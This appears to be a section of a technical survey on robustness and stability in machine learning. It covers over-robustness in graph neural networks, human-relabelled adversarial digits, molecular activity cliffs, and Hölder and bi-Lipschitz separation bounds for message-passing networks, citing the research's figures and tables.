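Training on worst-case examples can improve ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found this for handwritten digits when the training set was small. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks with separate normalisation layers for clean and worst-case images, then used only the layers for clean images at test time. This raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%.

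### True invariance and plain smoothing

A simple example shows why augmentation can help much more than a general penalty. Suppose the correct answer is 3x₁, a second input x₂ is irrelevant, and the network is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. There are 20 training examples, the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and the answers contain noise of variance 1. Ordinary training then gives each weight an average squared error of 1/20 = 0.05, so the expected squared error on new inputs is 0.10, excluding the noise.

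A strong penalty on the slope along x₂ removes half of this error, because the correct slope is 0. Along x₁, even the best penalty only reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.0497, since a stronger one would pull w₁ too far below 3. If the noise variance were 100 instead of 1, the best penalty would reduce the error along x₁ from 5 to 3.2. Penalizing a slope whose correct value isn't 0 is therefore worthwhile mainly when the answers are very noisy or there are few examples.

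Shifting or mirroring a photograph is like changing x₂, and so is renumbering a graph's nodes, which message passing ignores by design. Input noise, Jacobian penalties and weight limits apply to both kinds of direction. They helped most clearly on MNIST with corrupted labels and in the two-input regressions, where fitting the noise was a bigger problem than smoothing away real detail. In the Swiss roll experiment, unlike the other noise experiments, the researchers knew the shape of the data and could choose the noise directions to match it.

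## Can a network be too stable?

Training a network to ignore a change makes sense only if the change leaves the correct answer the same. A person can check this for a photograph by looking at both versions, but checking is much harder for a graph, because nobody can tell by looking at a citation network of thousands of papers whether two missing citations change the subject of one of them.

Researchers usually allow a limited number of edge edits and assume that the correct label stays the same. But two edits, a tiny change to a graph with thousands of edges, can remove the whole neighbourhood of a node that has only two neighbours. Most nodes in real networks have few neighbours. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that a limit of 5% of the edges in the Cora citation network allows 263 edits, which an attacker could concentrate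 on a few papers. Requiring every node to keep its degree doesn't solve the problem, because swapping the endpoints of random pairs of edges can rewire the whole graph without changing any degree.

### Graphs with a computable correct label

Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs for which they could calculate each node's most likely class. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes of about equal size. Two nodes share an edge with a probability of 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they aren't, so a node has about as many neighbours as a paper in Cora does. Each node also has 21 features, which are random numbers whose averages depend on its class. K is the distance between the two classes' averages, in standard deviations of the noise, so a larger K makes the features more informative. The task is to predict the class of a newly added node.

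An edge to a member of a class multiplies the odds that a node belongs to that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. If a new node has two neighbours, both in class A, and its features favour neither class, the odds are 4.2² = 17.6 to 1 that it belongs to A. Deleting both edges leaves only the features, which at K = 1 favour the wrong class for about a third of nodes. The deletions therefore change the most likely label for about a third of nodes with two neighbours in the same class.

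The table shows how often the most likely label changed when the researchers connected the new node to members of the other class. The accuracy columns give the best possible accuracy on unaltered graphs.

| K | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy, features and edges | Label changed, 1 new edge | 2 new edges | 4 new edges | Degree + 2 new edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 31.2% | 73.0% | 100% |
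| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 14.1% | 47.0% | 80.5% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

The 99.4% in the last column is almost inevitable. A node with four neighbours gets six new ones, so the other class leads by at least two edges, and at K = 1 fewer than 1% of nodes have features strong enough to outweigh that lead. The columns for one and two new edges are more surprising, because even the strictest limits on edge edits would allow these changes.

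### Adversarial and over-robust graphs

The classifier that always picks the most likely label serves as the reference classifier g. Suppose a network f agrees with g on the original graph. Gosch and colleagues then distinguish two failures on an altered graph:

- The graph is adversarial if g keeps its label and f changes its prediction.
- The graph is over-robust if g changes its label and f keeps its prediction.

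A network that gives every node the same label has no adversarial graphs, because its prediction never changes. It would therefore get a perfect score on the usual measure of robustness, but it is over-robust wherever the reference label changes.

One way to measure over-robustness is to compare two averages. The first is the number of edge changes a node's prediction survives, divided by the node's degree and averaged over the nodes. The second is calculated the same way, except that the count stops as soon as the reference label changes. Suppose a node has four neighbours, and its prediction survives four edge changes but its reference label survives only two. Its two values are 1.0 and 0.5, so half of its apparent robustness is over-robustness.

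They tested six graph network architectures and let the attack change as many edges per node as the node had neighbours. The attack connected each node to the members of the other class whose features were most similar to its own. All six architectures showed substantial over-robustness whenever the edges mattered for the prediction. For a GCN at K = 0.5, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the apparent robustness. Under Nettack, a stronger attack which searches for changes that fool the network, the figure was 11.4%.

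Part of this over-robustness comes from missing information. The reference classifier has access to the labels of the training nodes, but an ordinary GCN receives only their features. At K = 0.5, the features alone identify a node's class only 59% of the time, so the GCN often can't detect that a node's new neighbours belong to the other class, especially when the attack has chosen them for their similarity to the node.

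Label propagation supplies some of this information. It spreads class scores F along the edges by repeating

F ← αÂF + (1 − α)Y

where Â is the normalised adjacency matrix and α is between 0 and 1. Y holds the known labels, plus the GCN's predictions for the other nodes. Adding this step reduced the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy, and it often made the network more robust to adversarial changes too.

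### Optimal robustness and accuracy together

In the example by Tsipras and colleagues in the previous section, no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust. Gosch and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears for a newly added node if robustness only means agreeing with the reference label. They consider the sum

error on unaltered graphs + λ₁ · adversarial error + λ₂ · over-robust error

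where the last two terms are the probabilities that an allowed change produces an adversarial or an over-robust graph. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ can be any numbers that are not negative. If the available functions include a classifier with the lowest possible error on unaltered graphs, and the reference g is also such a classifier, the proof takes three steps:

1. If f is the same as g, the two always agree, so there are no adversarial or over-robust graphs and the last two terms are 0, their lowest possible value.
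2. The first term is also as low as it can be, because g has the lowest possible error.
3. The sum therefore reaches its minimum only if every term with a positive weight does. Any f that minimises the sum must have the lowest possible error on unaltered graphs.

The result depends heavily on which label counts as correct. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the attack reverses the weak features that the most accurate classifier relies on, which changes that classifier's label for about 99% of inputs. If we treat that classifier's labels as correct, most of the attacked inputs no longer count as adversarial. The conflict remains for anyone who believes the attack leaves the true label unchanged.

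The theorem also doesn't establish that ordinary graph networks can represent the best classifier, or that training would find it.

### Real citation networks

No reference classifier is available for real graphs, so Gosch and colleagues used a node's degree as a rough guide to how many edits should change its label. In the artificial graphs where edges mattered, the most likely label changed on average after no more edits than the node had neighbours. On Cora-ML, a related citation network, most of a GCN's predictions stayed the same after several times as many edits as the node had neighbours. For papers with a single link, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten edits. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most robust quarter of predictions are over-robust.

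This evidence is weak because a paper's text may determine its subject. If a paper with one citation is clearly about genetics, adding ten misleading citations doesn't make it about neural networks, so the GCN's prediction should stay the same. In the artificial graphs with large K, where the features are highly informative, a node's label likewise usually stays the same after more changes than the node has neighbours.

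### Handwritten digits with new labels

For images, people can act as the reference classifier. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits until people read them differently, for example by changing 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. They then tested a network proven to label 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. This guarantee is based on the assumption that the correct label stays the same. The network's labels matched people's on 63% of 100 automatically altered digits within this limit, and on only 12% of 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand.

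A limit of 0.4 is unusually large, since a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 were more over-robust than an ordinary network.

Replacing pixel distance with a better measure is difficult. An ideal distance would place every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. With such a distance and one labelled example of each digit, anyone could classify every image correctly by choosing the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding this distance is as hard as the classification task.

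An imperfect distance can still help. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, measure how far a change moves an image towards other classes. For a change δ to an image x, the score is

max over u of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u)

where u ranges over the directions in which the correct label eventually changes, and g(x, u) is the distance to that point. If the only such direction leads to a different label after 10 units, a 5-unit step in that direction scores 0.5 and a 5-unit step at right angles to it scores 0. In practice, the researchers estimate the directions from training images with other labels. On ImageNet photographs, noise, blur and compression got low scores even when they changed the pixels a lot. The score is only as good as the training images, however, because it can miss a direction that none of them represents.

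### Molecules with measured labels

In drug discovery, laboratory measurements can show whether a small change to a molecule's graph has changed the correct answer. Chemists call two similar molecules an activity cliff if their potency differs greatly. *GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used 30 datasets in which activity-cliff pairs are more than 90% similar by at least one of three measures but differ in potency at least tenfold.

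For one protein target, the researchers compared the difference in potency between the two molecules in each pair with the distance between their internal representations. The rank correlation was 0.04 for a GCN and 0.10 for another message-passing network, and both networks gave the paired molecules very similar representations. The researchers' own network, GraphCliff, adjusts how much information each atom receives from distant parts of the molecule. This raised the correlation to 0.21, which is still low.

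The prediction errors below are averages over all 30 datasets. Potency is on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means the predicted potency is off by a factor of ten. A fingerprint is a list of the small substructures in a molecule.

| Model | Error, molecules in cliffs | Error, other molecules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCliff | 0.757 | 0.619 | 0.138 |
| Support vector machine with fingerprints | 0.751 | 0.629 | 0.122 |
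| GCN | 0.974 | 0.892 | 0.082 |
| Message-passing network | 1.120 | 1.087 | 0.033 |

Kim and colleagues blame the poor results of ordinary graph networks on their failure to separate similar molecules. But these networks are also much worse on other molecules, and they lose less accuracy on cliffs than GraphCliff does, so poor separation can't be the whole problem, though it may be part of it.

Whether two molecules form a cliff also depends on how we describe them. According to *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026), some molecules that differ only in their three-dimensional arrangement have identical fingerprints. If their potencies differ, the data appear to contain one molecule with two different labels, and no model that receives only the fingerprint can predict both potencies.

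### Different graphs, nearly the same output

A network can only give two graphs different predictions if its internal representation keeps them apart. The stability bounds in earlier sections don't ensure this, because they limit only how much the output can change. Separation requires a lower bound as well. A function F is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants c and C such that, for any two graphs,

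c · d(G, H) ≤ ‖F(G) − F(H)‖ ≤ C · d(G, H)

The ratio C/c is the distortion. A weaker lower bound, called lower Hölder, replaces d on the left with d^α, where α > 1. If α = 2, two graphs at distance 0.01 may have outputs only about 0.0001 apart.

Davidson and Dym (2024), in *On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks*, studied how well common networks satisfy such bounds. Each node in these networks applies a function to its neighbours' features and adds up the results. If the function is a layer of ReLUs, then for any fixed weights some different collections of features have exactly the same sum. Davidson and Dym therefore average over random weights and require, for every pair of inputs,

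average over w of ( ‖f(x; w) − f(x′; w)‖ / d(x, x′)^α )² ≥ c²

The main example compares the collections {−ε, ε} and {−2ε, 2ε}, which are 2ε apart. A ReLU with threshold b maps each number x to max(x − b, 0), and the outputs are summed over each collection. If b is above 2ε, both sums are 0. If b is below −2ε, both sums are −2b. The sums differ only when b is between −2ε and 2ε, and then by at most ε.

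If b is uniformly random between −1 and 1, the squared difference averages (4/3)ε³, so the typical difference is about 1.15 · ε^1.5. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes this difference a thousand times smaller. With 64 random thresholds and ε = 0.001, the chance that any of them distinguishes the two collections is only about 12%.

A smooth function such as a sigmoid usually distinguishes the two collections, but only slightly. They have the same sum, so the function's linear term cancels, leaving a difference proportional to ε². Larger collections can also have equal sums of squares, cubes and so on, which cancels further terms.

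Sorting avoids both problems. The sorted lists are (−ε, ε) and (−2ε, 2ε), and a weighted sum of the entries with weights b₁ and b₂ changes by ε(b₁ − b₂), which is proportional to ε.

The table shows the exponents for collections of n items and for networks with K rounds of message passing, where d is the Tree Mover's Distance.

| Method | α, one collection | α, K rounds | α for K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
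| ReLU, then sum | 1.5 | at least 1 + (K + 1)/2 | at least 3 |
| Smooth function, then sum | at least n | at least 2^(K+1) | at least 16 |
| Sort, then weighted sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three rounds, moving the two graphs in one of the hardest pairs 10 times closer together can make their outputs 1,000 times closer for ReLU and 10¹⁶ times closer for smooth activation functions. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits, so a computer may store the two outputs as identical even though they differ in theory.

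### Graph pairs that standard networks cannot separate

Davidson and Dym built such pairs by placing the ±ε collections at the leaves of trees and combining the trees into deeper ones. They then trained networks to tell the two trees in each pair apart. The GIN, the GCN, an attention network and their own ReLU and smooth networks all scored 50%, no better than guessing. Two new networks scored 100%:

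- SortMPNN sorts the neighbours' features before combining them.
- AdaptMPNN chooses each ReLU threshold between the smallest and largest value in the neighbourhood, and also records those two values and the number of neighbours.

AdaptMPNN's perfect score doesn't mean it always separates similar graphs well. Its thresholds fall between −ε and ε or between −2ε and 2ε here because the neighbourhood contains no other values. If a collection also contains −1 and 1, the thresholds spread out again. Davidson and Dym expect its worst case to be about as bad as the ordinary ReLU network's.

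Better separation brought much smaller gains on ordinary data. In one test, SortMPNN beat the GIN on all five small graph collections, including MUTAG (91.0% against 89.4%) and PROTEINS (76.5% against 76.2%), but the gains were smaller than the standard deviations. On ZINC, SortMPNN and the GIN were tested as components of a more powerful network. SortMPNN had the lower error in five of eight versions, but the GIN had the lowest error overall (0.102 against 0.104). The pairs of graphs that are hardest to separate may be rare in these datasets.

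### Two-sided bounds for fixed weights

In *FSW-GNN*, Sverdlov, Dym and colleagues (2024) proved a two-sided bound that doesn't average over the weights. Their network also sorts the neighbours' features, but it then treats the sorted list as a step function on the interval from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly that function varies at several frequencies. The length of the output doesn't depend on the number of neighbours, whereas SortMPNN requires the largest possible neighbourhood size to be known in advance.

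The proof compares the distance between two graphs' outputs with the distance between the graphs. If both distances consist of finitely many linear pieces on a bounded region, and both are 0 for exactly the same pairs of graphs, then their ratio stays between two positive constants. Without the linear pieces, the ratio can shrink to 0, as x²/x does when x approaches 0, even though x² and x are both 0 only at x = 0. Networks with smooth functions fail in this way. ReLU sums fail the condition on zeros because they give some different graphs the same output.

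The theorem applies to almost every choice of weights, but only for graphs of limited size with bounded features, and only for a version of the network whose learned update functions are linear. It doesn't give values for c and C, so the distortion may be very large, and Sverdlov and colleagues can't rule out that it grows with depth.

The network did well on tasks that require sending information across a graph. It carried a feature up to 15 steps with 100% accuracy on three kinds of graph, while the other networks failed at shorter distances on at least some of these graphs. Its performance declined beyond 20 steps.

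It beat a GCN, an attention network and SortMPNN on six of nine node-classification datasets. But on Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages, it scored 51.2%, while SortMPNN scored 78.1%. The same proof technique shows that SortMPNN is also bi-Lipschitz, so a two-sided bound doesn't determine a network's accuracy.

*Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (Dym, Wellershoff and colleagues, 2025) has since estimated the distortion for a single sorting step. With suitable weights, the bound grows with the square of the number of points and doesn't depend on how many features each point has. Sorting 100 neighbours instead of 10 therefore makes the bound 100 times larger. A bound for a whole network would have to combine many such steps.

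*Toward bilipshiz geometric models* (2025) proves that two-sided bounds are impossible for a class of message-passing networks that use the distances between points in space. For example, if three points lie in a straight line, each 1 unit from the next, moving the middle point sideways by 0.01 changes its distance to each neighbour by only 0.00005. If the network's output changes at most in proportion to the changes in these distances, it hardly responds to the move, and the response shrinks relative to the move as the move gets smaller.

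### Which differences should a network preserve?

In *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks*, a thesis that includes the FSW-GNN work, Sverdlov (2026) argues that distinguishing two graphs is not enough if the network's representations of them can still be almost the same. But a bi-Lipschitz representation has to preserve every structural difference that its graph distance measures, including those that don't affect the correct answer.

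In *WILTing Trees*, Negishi, Gärtner and Welke (2025) examined which differences trained networks preserve. For each graph, they found the k graphs with the most similar representations. They then took the average difference in label between the graph and all the other graphs, and subtracted the average difference between the graph and these k neighbours. In a classification task, a graph scores 0.5 if all its neighbours share its label and half of the other graphs do not. The average score over all graphs is the alignment between the network's distances and the labels.

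Training consistently increased this alignment across 48 message-passing networks. With k = 1, the alignment's rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.70 on Mutagenicity, a set of molecules, and 0.49 on ENZYMES. On a third dataset, for predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, better-aligned networks had smaller errors, with a correlation of −0.57. Alignment with purely structural distances didn't consistently improve with training or correlate with performance.

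This suggests that accurate networks bring some structurally different graphs together and move some similar ones apart. The correlation with label alignment partly follows from the networks' design, though. They predict labels from the same representations that the researchers compared, so a network that predicts well will usually place graphs with the same label near one another.
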